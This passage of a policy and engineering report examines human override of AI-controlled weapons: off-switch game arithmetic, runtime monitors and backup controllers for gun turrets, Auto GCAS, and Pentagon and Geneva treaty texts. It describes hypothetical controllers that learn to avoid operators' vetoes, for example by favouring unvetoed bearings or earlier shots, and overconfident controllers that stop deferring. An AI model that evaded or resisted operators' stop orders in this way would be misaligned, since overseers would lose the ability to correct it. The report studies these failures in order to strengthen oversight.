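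Developers can't discard the interrupted runs either, because this is also likely to introduce a bias, as Orseau and Armstrong warn. Safety officers tend to stop exercises when something unusual happens, so discarding those runs would leave the controller with the least practice in unusual situations.

The simplest protection is to stop the learning before the weapon enters service. If the model is fixed, nothing an operator does at sea can change it, and developers only have to worry about interruptions during training. If the weapon keeps learning in service, every veto becomes training data, even if nobody intended it.

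### The off-switch game

An operator's veto is usually evidence about whether the machine was doing the right thing, unlike the interruption in the warehouse example. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what follows if a machine takes that evidence into account.

In their game, a robot's objective is to do what is best for a person, but it has incomplete information about what that is. It can act without giving the person a chance to stop it, it can propose the action and wait, or it can switch itself off. If it waits, the person decides whether to let it proceed.

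In this invented example, an action is worth +10 if it is right, −20 if it is wrong and 0 if someone stops it. The robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is right, and the operator judges correctly 80% of the time.

Acting immediately: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2

Waiting for the operator: (0.6 × 0.8 × 10) − (0.4 × 0.2 × 20) = 3.2

Switching itself off is worth 0, so waiting is clearly best. The operator wrongly stops some good actions, but this costs much less than the bad ones that the operator prevents. At 95% confidence the order changes:

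Acting immediately: (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 20) = 8.5

Waiting for the operator: (0.95 × 0.8 × 10) − (0.05 × 0.2 × 20) = 7.4

The robot now scores better by going ahead, because the operator will stop far more good actions than bad ones. If the operator judges correctly 80% of the time, going ahead becomes the better choice once the robot's confidence that the action is good exceeds 8/9, or about 89%. A more accurate operator raises this threshold.

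| How often the operator judges correctly | Confidence above which acting immediately scores higher than waiting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 97% |
| 99% | 99.5% |
| 100% | Never |

The last row illustrates the main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. If the person always judges correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it is at all unsure whether the action is good or bad. In the first row, the operator is right only half the time, so a stop carries no information and waiting is never better than both alternatives.

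Assuming that the operator is 80% accurate may be optimistic if the operator and the controller find the same cases hard. If the operator still approves 80% of the right actions but catches only half of the wrong ones, waiting is worth 0.8 when the controller is 60% confident. That is only slightly better than acting or switching off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot shouldn't always defer to a human. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. They also show that designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as unsure as possible, because it would be of little use.

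The more serious danger for a learned controller is false confidence. In the example, a robot that is 95% confident goes ahead because it expects to score 8.5. If it is right only 60% of the time, it averages −2, whereas waiting would have given it 3.2. Overconfidence therefore removes the incentive to wait when waiting would help most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that a machine overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct. Networks can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training, so high confidence is a poor reason to let a controller proceed without the operator.

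In the game, the robot makes only one decision, and it can learn what the person wants only from the person's use of the switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) keeps these simplifications but removes some others. It allows any pattern of beliefs and any pattern of human error, because the original game's statistical assumptions are usually unrealistic. The robot's choice then depends on five statistics. The analysis still assumes that the machine calculates expected values in this way, which an actual controller may not do.

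### Whether a gun controller could have such an incentive

The natural objection is that none of this applies to a gun. The aiming network described earlier consists of 4,738 numbers. It has no information about an operator or a stop button and makes no plans, so there is no reason to expect it to weigh whether to obey. Colijn and Podar list resistance to shutdown among the risks of autonomous weapons, but they support this with an imagined unit that refuses a recall order and with a theoretical paper about much more general systems.

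This objection works against the off-switch game, which needs a robot that reasons about a person, but not against the warehouse example. The warehouse robot has no model of a person either. It stays indoors because going outside led to less reward on average, and a very simple network can learn that through training.

A gun's controller could learn a similar bias in an exercise. A safety officer might often stop the gun when it points towards the eastern edge of the range, because fishing boats sometimes pass there. If a stopped engagement scores zero, a controller that chooses among targets would learn to favour those in the west. This would look like good behaviour on the range, but in a real attack the ship's gun would be slow to engage missiles from the east. An operator would be unlikely to notice the pattern, because each choice of target could look reasonable.

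The scoring can also work against the operator's veto more directly. If a hit earns more reward the sooner it comes, and an operator's stop earns nothing, training favours shots that come early. The operator then has less time to judge each target, even though the developers meant only to reward speed.

Both examples are hypothetical, and both require a controller with some choice over what to engage or when. A network that only points the gun at a target somebody else has selected has very little opportunity to develop such habits. A fixed network trained on recorded examples of good aiming has even less, because its training involved no reward that an interruption could reduce. In these networks, a wrong label or an unfamiliar input is much more likely to cause harm than any incentive. Software like Centaur has more opportunity to develop such habits because it learns from reward, plans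 manoeuvres and signals the pilot when to fire.

Developers can check for the effect without examining the inside of the network. They can train two copies of a controller in the same simulator, one with interruptions and one without, then test both on the same targets with nobody interrupting. If the copy trained with interruptions fires earlier or avoids certain bearings, and the difference is larger than the difference between two copies trained the same way, the interruptions have affected what it learned.

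## Backup controllers and monitors that are not learned

Comparing trained copies of a network can reveal a dangerous tendency, but it can't prove that the network will never swing a gun towards its own ship. Engineers can instead use the simplex architecture, in which a small hand-written program monitors the network and takes control in time to prevent this. The safety proof then covers that program rather than the network.

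The learned controller outputs a command, such as a turning speed. A runtime monitor, which checks the controller during operation, predicts how the command would move the gun. If the gun would stay within its limits, the monitor passes the command to the motors. Otherwise, it switches control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. This cycle repeats many times a second.

The idea predates the current interest in neural networks. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a backup controller meant to let factories and defence systems install new software without risking a breakdown. The backup works differently from the main controller, because identical copies of a program share the same design errors and a majority vote among them doesn't help. It only has to meet the same basic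 requirements, not do everything the main controller does. In a demonstration, a computer balanced an upside-down pendulum while audience members put bugs into the control software, and the bugs could not make its control worse.

A command is safe to carry out if the backup controller could still cope with the result, as Sha (2008) points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The monitor doesn't need to establish that the command is a good one, which Sha notes is often impossible. His example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated control software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a second, simpler controller can handle. Boeing based the simpler controller on the one it had used for decades in the 747.

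Sha also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designers have assumed. A monitor that shares a processor with the network may not meet the first condition. Sha's group was working on putting the verified controller into field-programmable gate arrays, the kind of chip used in the M197's control panel, so that a fault in an operating system couldn't affect it.

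The standards organisation ASTM now has an aviation standard for such designs, F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It is meant mainly for drones, and its examples include an autopilot that uses machine learning. Developers can change the complex software after certification with less repeated work, because the safety case depends on the monitor and the backup. That would suit a team like the one that retrained the X-62A's software daily.

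### Why the switch has to come early

A monitor that waits until the gun breaks a rule intervenes too late. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain why by distinguishing the constraint set from the safe set. The constraint set contains every state that currently breaks no rule. The safe set contains only those from which the backup can keep the system within the rules from then on. A car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles per hour is still in the constraint set because it hasn't hit anything, but it is outside the safe set because no brakes can stop it in time.

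For a gun turret, the safe set depends on its speed and its distance from the sector it must not enter. Suppose that the turret turns at up to 60 degrees per second and can brake at 120 degrees per second squared. Its stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the braking rate:

60² ÷ (2 × 120) = 15 degrees

If 0.1 seconds pass between the monitor's measurement and the start of braking, the turret turns another 60 × 0.1 = 6 degrees, so the monitor must act at least 21 degrees before the edge of the sector. If it acted at 15 degrees, the barrel would still be turning at about 38 degrees per second when it crossed the edge.

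A slower turret can safely get closer:

| Distance from the forbidden sector | Fastest speed from which the backup can stop in time |
|---|---|
| 21 degrees or more | 60 degrees per second (its top speed) |
| 10 degrees | 38 degrees per second |
| 5 degrees | 25 degrees per second |
| 1 degree | 8 degrees per second |

The ship keeps the 21 degrees of its field of fire on each side of the sector, but the gun has to arrive there more slowly.

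These figures assume that the turret doesn't speed up during the delay, but a faulty network might well speed it up. If the motors can accelerate the turret as quickly as the brakes can slow it, a turret moving at 30 degrees per second reaches 42 degrees per second before braking starts. It needs about 11 degrees to stop, instead of the 7 that the simple formula gives. Engineers therefore have to design the monitor for the worst command the network could send.

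Blocking the shot is easier than stopping the turret, but it still requires some margin. A gun firing 4,500 rounds a minute releases seven or eight in 0.1 seconds. If the barrel is turning at full speed, the monitor has to cut off firing 6 degrees early.

The proof holds only if its assumptions about the machine are correct. If wear halves the braking rate, the stopping distance doubles to 30 degrees and the monitor has to act at 36. Designers can add a buffer for this and test the brakes regularly. A sensor that reports the wrong bearing is harder to deal with, particularly if the network and the monitor both read it. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that incoming data are plausible and that each component is still sending signals.

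### What the backup does once it has control

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery controller, which gets the machine out of danger and then returns control, from a reversionary controller, which takes over the rest of the job and usually does it less well. On a gun, a recovery controller would brake the turret before it reached the closed sector. A turret can stop, whereas an aeroplane has to keep flying and might need to circle in a safe place, but a stopped gun cannot defend a ship under attack. A reversionary controller would keep aiming with a simple rule-based loop, which might still hit a missile that flies straight.

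*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the backup doesn't need to do everything the learned controller does. If it did the whole job well enough, there would be little reason to have the network. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance, their term for this family of methods, when a simple controller would meet the requirements. The extra monitor and switch cost money, can fail, and give an attacker more to interfere with.

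Designers must also decide when the network regains control. If this happens as soon as the danger has passed, the network may drive the gun straight back toward the limit, and the gun will jerk back and forth as control switches between the network and the backup. This rapid switching, called chatter, wears out motors. A latched design keeps the backup in control until a further condition is met, such as a person's approval. For a turret, it might be sensible to return control automatically after one intervention but lock out the network after several in quick succession.

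### Switching controllers or filtering commands

A safety filter leaves the network in control but changes any command that would take the system out of the safe set, usually to the nearest permitted command. For the turret, the filter would cap the speed using the table above. If the network asked for 50 degrees per second at a distance of 10 degrees, the motors would receive a command for 38.

The difference between switching and filtering matters most when a target flies close to a closed sector. Suppose the gun is turning at 15 degrees per second to follow an aircraft. A monitor that switches would step in about 2.4 degrees from the sector's edge and brake the gun to a stop. If the aircraft then turned back, the gun would have to catch up with it. A filtered gun would have slowed gradually and might still be close behind.

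Researchers disagree about whether switching or filtering is smoother. Hobbs and colleagues associate chatter with switching and present smooth intervention as an advantage of filters, though filters need more computation. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, list chattering as a drawback of filters. They object to switching because it lets the network operate only where engineers have certified the backup. To address this in mobile robots, their system chooses among several backups as conditions change. In their tests, the robots stayed safe despite deliberately introduced faults, even with a main controller that had learned by imitation.

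Other work on neural controllers aims to make interventions rarer. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes the Neural Simplex Architecture, which pairs a neural network with a verified baseline controller. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), the architecture also passes some information from the baseline controller to the network, which reduces unnecessary switches. Information should not flow freely in the other direction, because a faulty network could then corrupt its own backup.

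A filter can also interfere with behaviour that the network has learned. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) compared two ways of protecting drones from collision when satellite navigation was poor. Filtering the drones' actions did not measurably improve safety. Adjusting the positions given to the learned controller to allow for the worst case cut near-collisions by 90%. The paper's explanation is that the action filter looked only one step ahead and disrupted avoidance manoeuvres that took several steps.

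That is a good reason to give a network cautious inputs, but they don't replace a monitor, because the drone still avoids the collision only if the network responds well. A gun designer could correct the inputs to improve everyday performance and keep a written limit on the outputs for when the network fails.

Another option is to give the network only a small share of the control. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), a network adds a correction to a conventional controller on a model of an F-18, and a filter limits the size of that correction. The combination gave the best overall results when the model had to recover from loss of control. Suppose a turret's conventional controller turns the gun at 5 degrees per second for each degree of aiming error, and the network may add at most 5 degrees per second. Against a stationary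 target, a network stuck at its maximum would leave the gun 1 degree off. The gun couldn't spin out of control, but its shots would miss by about 17 metres at a range of one kilometre.

### False alarms and the F-16 that pulls itself up

Each false alarm that triggers an intervention interrupts the weapon's operation, and even a low error rate per check can produce frequent false alarms. If a monitor checks the turret 100 times a second and raises a false alarm in one check in a million, it will average one every 2.8 hours, or about two in a six-hour watch. Requiring three bad readings in a row would remove most alarms caused by momentary noise, but it would also add 0.02 seconds to the delay, so at full speed the monitor would need another 1.2 degrees of margin.

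The best-known system of this kind, the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), involves the same trade-off. In this case the unverified controller is the pilot. Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path an F-16 would follow if it pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored terrain map. When waiting any longer would leave too little room, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up.

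In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for him to recover. Around the third call, the F-16's automatic recovery system took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

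The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The designers therefore needed to know how late it could act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not annoy an alert pilot, who would already have pulled up.

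Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory, which developed the system, also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. It says such crashes account for three-quarters of F-16 deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in the last two months of 2014, as the Air Force was beginning to install the system. The system remains in service, and a photograph in the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows a technician working on its components in March 2026.

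Auto GCAS must record data about every activation, so its successes are easier to count than vetoes by air-defence crews. But a similar system wouldn't necessarily work as well for every weapon decision, because Auto GCAS prevents collisions with the ground, which are always a mistake, and the ground's position is fixed and mapped.

### What a monitor has no simple rule for

A monitor with hand-written rules can compare measurements with limits to check where a barrel points, how fast it turns and whether a zone is closed. Engineers have no comparable rule for deciding whether a target is hostile, which depends partly on what its crew intends, or whether it is lawful, which can change when a soldier surrenders.

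Designers can write partial rules for a monitor, which could block fire at any track that gives a valid friendly reply, lies outside a permitted area or flies too slowly to be a missile. Each rule would prevent some mistakes, but a target that passes them all might still be an airliner in the wrong place. Patriot's written criteria also used measurable features, and a Tornado with a broken transponder met them.

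*Synergistic Simplex* applies the architecture to perception as well as control. On a weapon, a similar check might use a second sensor to confirm that an object exists where the software reports one. This might have prevented the April 2003 launch that killed the F/A-18 pilot, because the ballistic missile on the screen didn't exist. It would not have saved Iran Air Flight 655, because the aircraft was where the radar showed it.

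There is also no good backup for the choice of target. The simplest is to hold fire when the software is unsure whether a contact is hostile, but that may lose the ship. Stopping a turret as it approaches a closed sector, by contrast, is safe and easy to verify.

Even physical limits become harder to set when several weapons work together. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* notes that each machine in a group can run its own monitor, but that engineers must then reason about how the machines interact. For example, two turrets might each correctly stop at the edge of a closed sector but together leave one side of the ship undefended.

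| | Written monitor and backup | Human override |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 0.1 seconds in the turret example | About 8 seconds to judge a target in the earlier example |
| Scope | Only limits that engineers wrote beforehand | Anything the person notices and has a control for |
| Judgement | None beyond the rule | Can weigh context and unexpected facts |
| Typical failures | Bad sensor data, worn brakes, an out-of-date zone, a design error | Inattention, haste, misplaced trust in the machine, poor information |

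ASTM's standard allows a person to serve as the recovery function. A person would be far too slow to do this for the turret, which turns 480 degrees in 8 seconds at full speed. When the software has labelled a slow helicopter hostile, a person may have enough time and, unlike the software, can ask what the helicopter is doing there.

### Who should prevail when they disagree

The pilot has final authority over Auto GCAS and can interrupt a recovery, choose a lower level of protection for low flying, or turn the system off. An unconscious pilot cannot override it, so the system works when it is most needed. A mistaken override mainly endangers the pilot, whereas a gunner who wrongly overrides a monitor endangers other people.

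For guns, a better starting rule is that either the operator or the monitor can stop a shot, even if the other has ordered or allowed it. The operator's veto also covers shots from a backup controller. This rule reduces unwanted firing, but a mistaken stop by either one can leave the ship undefended.

If an operator orders fire at a missile in a sector closed to protect a friendly frigate, the monitor should block the shot, since the operator may have forgotten the frigate or never known about it. But if the frigate has since left, the block is wrong. The commander should therefore be able to reopen the sector through a separate control, preferably before an attack, but the operator should not have a button that fires through any closed sector. Nobody should be able to reopen a sector that contains the ship's own structure, even in combat.

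The rule is harder to defend when the monitor is faulty. Suppose a bearing sensor reads 40 degrees off, so the monitor blocks fire at a missile in an open sector. A bypass would help here, but operators would also use it when the monitor was right. Say the monitor blocks 1,000 shots that operators want to take, and 990 of those blocks are correct. Operators who correctly judge whether to trust the monitor 95% of the time would bypass 9 or 10 of the 10 mistaken blocks, but also about 50 of the correct ones, or roughly five dangerous shots for each useful one. The bypass is worth having only if losing a defensive shot is more than about five times as bad as firing where the gun shouldn't. This may be true in a missile raid, but it is very unlikely in peacetime.

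Designers can improve these odds by showing why the monitor has blocked a shot. A second bearing sensor of a different type would let the display distinguish "sector closed" from "bearing sensors disagree". The operator could not bypass a closed sector, but if the sensors disagreed, the operator could switch to a manual path and check the barrel's direction through an optical sight. A mechanical cam like the one on the old 5-inch gun would still protect the ship's structure.

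Auto GCAS doesn't intervene if a subsystem it needs has failed. This is sensible for an aircraft, because a false manoeuvre could fly it into the ground. A gun monitor that did the same would let the network fire unchecked. After a sensor failure, the monitor should instead block the network's shots and leave the manual path available.

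## What governments and treaty drafts require

A weapon's designers can leave out a monitor, a stop button or a separate manual path unless a rule requires them to include it. The two texts that come closest to such a rule are the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which binds the U.S. military, and a set of elements for an international instrument, which governments have been drafting in Geneva and which is not binding so far. Both rely mainly on limits that people set before the weapon starts operating and on some way to switch it off. Neither requires a person to approve every shot or mentions a control path free of learned components.

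### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a person to approve each shot, since an officer who puts a ship's gun in automatic mode because missiles are on their way has already exercised judgment over the use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so the right level can differ between a gun guarding a quiet harbour and the same gun in a missile raid.

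Operator consent matters in the directive mainly because it determines how much scrutiny a weapon gets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a model of aircraft. Developers can skip the directive's senior review if the weapon has only a semi-autonomous mode. By this definition, a drone that locks on to a target its operator picked on the video is semi-autonomous, even if jamming then prevents the operator from calling it off.

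Most other autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The directive defines an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon as one whose operators have a veto: they can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It doesn't require every autonomous weapon to be operator-supervised. Developers have a reason to want the label, though, because an operator-supervised weapon can avoid senior review if it defends a crewed ship or a base against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and targets only equipment.

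Those attacks leave the least time for a veto. A gun that fires too soon for any veto could still fit the definition, since destroying an incoming missile would not be unacceptable damage. A better test is whether the operator could stop the gun from destroying a helicopter or an airliner during the same raid. If the designers can't show that the operator could, the weapon probably shouldn't get the exemption.

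The definition also requires the veto to work "in the event of a weapon system failure", and the directive lists software errors, jamming and unanticipated situations among the causes of failure. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring an independent override. A strict reviewer could reasonably conclude that a gun whose stop button runs through the fire-control program isn't operator-supervised.

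Even on that strict reading, the stop path may contain learned components, as long as they don't fail together with the rest of the system. The path only has to stop the weapon, and the directive doesn't require a way for a person to take over and aim.

Two provisions deal with deactivation. One requires an interface with clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. It sets no time limit and doesn't specify that the procedures must work after launch, so a drone whose functions an operator could switch only on the ground might satisfy it. The other, one of the department's ethical principles for artificial intelligence, calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that behave in unintended ways. This requirement is stronger because it covers deployed systems, but it is limited to unintended behavior. A drone flying as planned toward soldiers who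 have just surrendered isn't malfunctioning, though its commander would have good reason to stop it. The principle also doesn't specify whether a person or an automatic monitor stops the system.

The clearest rule about limits is that a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and an area that match its commander's intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A drone with no link can't get this input, so it must end the engagement on its own, which it can do only if it detects that it has left the area.

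The directive mentions non-AI parts only once, when it assigns the department's research chief to oversee testable requirements for them. It doesn't specify what those parts must do. It also applies the Pentagon's system-safety standard, under which independent safeguards can lower the software control category, whether or not they are learned.

A gun that always holds fire would not meet the directive, because minimising failures, according to the glossary, doesn't mean "never engaging targets". This is sensible for a ship's last defence, but it means that developers can't assume holding fire by default is safe in every situation.

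### The missing update and the people who may switch a weapon off

A presidential memorandum of early June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg News story, reports the deadline. It passed in early September, but by the start of December the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new directive. The Pentagon may have revised its policy without releasing the revision, so it is safest to treat the 2023 directive as the latest public version.

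The update could start with the definitions. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that they need updating and that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. For overrides, it would be more useful to take the failure clause, now part of a definition, and make it a requirement for every weapon that can fire without consent.

NSPM-11 also restricts vendors from disabling systems, which raises the question of who may hold an override. The 2023 directive mentions commanders and trained operators but gives vendors no role in stopping an engagement.

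Letting vendors switch off their recognisers remotely might save lives. A vendor that supplies a recogniser to many units may be the first to discover that its latest update labels ambulances as tanks, because no single crew sees enough cases to notice. The vendor could then switch the recogniser off before a warning had passed through the chain of command. But the vendor can't see whether a ship is relying on that recogniser against an incoming missile, and anyone who broke into the vendor's network could disarm many weapons at once.

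On balance, the restriction seems right for weapons in use, provided that vendors must report dangerous faults immediately and commanders can switch off the affected function themselves. The remaining risk is that commanders ignore the report. Disabling a weapon is also a poor way for a company to settle a dispute with the military over how it is used, since the people who depend on the weapon have no part in the dispute.

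In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which guides how it chooses targets, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision isn't classified, but the Pentagon hasn't released it, and the newest public edition dates from 2018.

The doctrine says that humans currently initiate actions, and it envisions systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In this report's terms, that would replace consent with a veto at most, because a person monitoring a system may not have a control that stops it. The doctrine also says that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

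Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice and the doctrine's new chapter is about the future, so the two are consistent. The practice the official described is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous target selection after review and sometimes without it. No published rule requires this practice, so the department could abandon it more easily than if it were written into a directive.

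### The Geneva text of December 2025

International drafting takes place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that states disagree over whether to add a protocol on autonomous weapons, to which humanitarian law already applies. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a text.

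Governments gave the drafting to a Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which met formally for 30 days over three years. The group's *Rolling text*, dated 18 December 2025, records wording it had provisionally agreed on.

The text covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks, so it excludes weapons that always need an operator's consent. It contains no consent requirement because requiring a person to approve every engagement would amount to banning all the weapons it is meant to regulate.

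A veto doesn't take a weapon outside the text, because the weapon can still engage if nobody uses the veto. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, which isn't an official record, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on 4 September 2026 that a system's capabilities are what matter, whatever its designers intended. Phalanx has both an automatic mode and one that waits for the operator, so it would seem to be covered whichever mode its crew had chosen. He also distinguished between a particular formation that people have identified and a class of targets from which the system chooses. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction.

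For weapons within its scope, the December text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it. Under the measure on deactivation, people should be able to switch a weapon off "in a timely manner", "and/or" the weapon should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A drone with no receiver could satisfy this measure with a timer. The timer would limit the damage, but a person who learned of a ceasefire two minutes after launch could not stop the drone.

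Jamming is a reason for the "and/or", but a drone could carry both a timer and the receive-only stop channel described earlier.

Another measure limits the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A further one bars the weapon from significantly modifying its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This is the only place where the December text addresses learning directly, and it leaves a gap. Suppose a drone's parameters are to attack tanks in one valley for ten minutes. If its recogniser keeps learning in flight and begins to label tractors as tanks, a government could argue that the parameters haven't changed, because the drone's instructions are still to attack tanks in that valley for ten minutes. The rule would close the gap if it also covered changes to the software that decides what fits each category.

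### What changed by September 2026

The experts adopted their final report overnight on 4–5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) gives the fullest account of what negotiators removed in the final hours. Other details come from a statement by Human Rights Watch's delegate on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), and from an automatic transcript of the 3 September session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

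| Subject | December 2025 text | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, a self-acting mechanism, or both | Draft of 1 September: an ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon |
| Mission parameters | No significant change by the weapon without human intervention | Draft of 1 September: only a human can change them |
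| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in both | Final report: references removed |
| Applicable law | International law, especially humanitarian law | Final report: humanitarian law only, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure due regard for them | Final report: reference removed |
| Manufacture and acquisition | States to refrain if a weapon can't comply with humanitarian law | Draft of 3 September: paragraph removed |

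Human Rights Watch doesn't list deactivation among the provisions dropped from the final report, so the report probably kept some version of it. The exact wording matters because changing "or" to "and" would mean that a timer alone is no longer enough.

The new word order in "control and human judgment" could also matter because, read literally, it requires only the judgment to be human. Human Rights Watch had urged states to attach "human" to both. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. If the final version includes that clarification, the change does little harm. Without it, a state could claim that a supervising program provides the control. The Pentagon's 2007 guide for unmanned systems similarly allows a machine to be the "authorized entity" that orders a robot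 to fire.

Dropping design and development from the rules is a more serious loss for overrides. A crew can't add a separate stop circuit to a gun during a war if the manufacturer routed every command through one processor. Rules that cover only weapon use can forbid commanders from using a gun they can't stop, but by then the navy has paid for the gun and may have nothing else to defend the ship with.

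During 2026 the drafts also gained provisions to make autonomous weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but the final report dropped all four terms. These provisions would have been hardest to meet with learned software, because engineers can't trace a network's choice to a particular line of code. Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and other states for weakening the text but doesn't attribute each deletion to a particular government. The US directive already requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. A government may well accept a standard it can interpret and revise by itself but refuse the same standard in an international text.

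In the draft of 3 September, the chair also replaced vague terms such as "substantially" with "material" to make the text technically clearer. The new wording probably does not help engineers much. If an update moves a recogniser's error rate from 0.5% to 0.6%, neither word determines whether the update needs human approval, whereas a numerical threshold or a required test would.

### The conference in November

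The treaty's members met from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Before the meeting, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations. Seventy of them were among the treaty's 128 members, about 55%, which is enough for a majority vote but short of consensus.

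The conference gave the experts two more years to work on an instrument. They are to recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members settled on "develop", according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The same report, based on Swiss public broadcasting, says most countries support binding rules, while the United States and Russia oppose them.

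Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one, pointing out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. Both assessments are fair, because the states that opposed binding rules have accepted work on an instrument but not that it will bind them, and they can still block an outcome in 2028.

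The experts could still change the wording of the override provisions. They could restore the references to design, or require both a timer and a way for a person to stop the weapon.

### How much control is enough

Turkey was ready to join the consensus in September on the understanding that the report created no new legal standards. Turkey said that references to control and judgment should not require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. It has a strong case on this point, because a ship's gun can't wait for a person when defending against the fastest missiles, and many ordinary guided missiles can't take orders after launch. A rule requiring constant control would ban weapons that armies have used for decades, some of which are more accurate than their replacements would be.

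The measures that Human Rights Watch defended are a responsible chain of command, limits on targets, time and area, human authority over the mission's parameters, and a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon. They don't require constant control, so a drone could fly alone for ten minutes and still comply with all of them. Turkey's objection is therefore a good reason not to require continuous manual control, but it doesn't justify leaving out a stop order.

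Turkey also said that the rule on mission parameters should not prevent autonomous functions, such as navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a human has authorised. This is easy to accept for navigation but harder for self-protection, because a drone that fires at whatever it classifies as a threat to itself is choosing targets, and the person who authorised "self-protection" before launch may not have foreseen whom it would shoot.

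Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also an automatic transcript. The United States also prefers national guidelines to binding rules. It sought flexibility over how people exercise judgment, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

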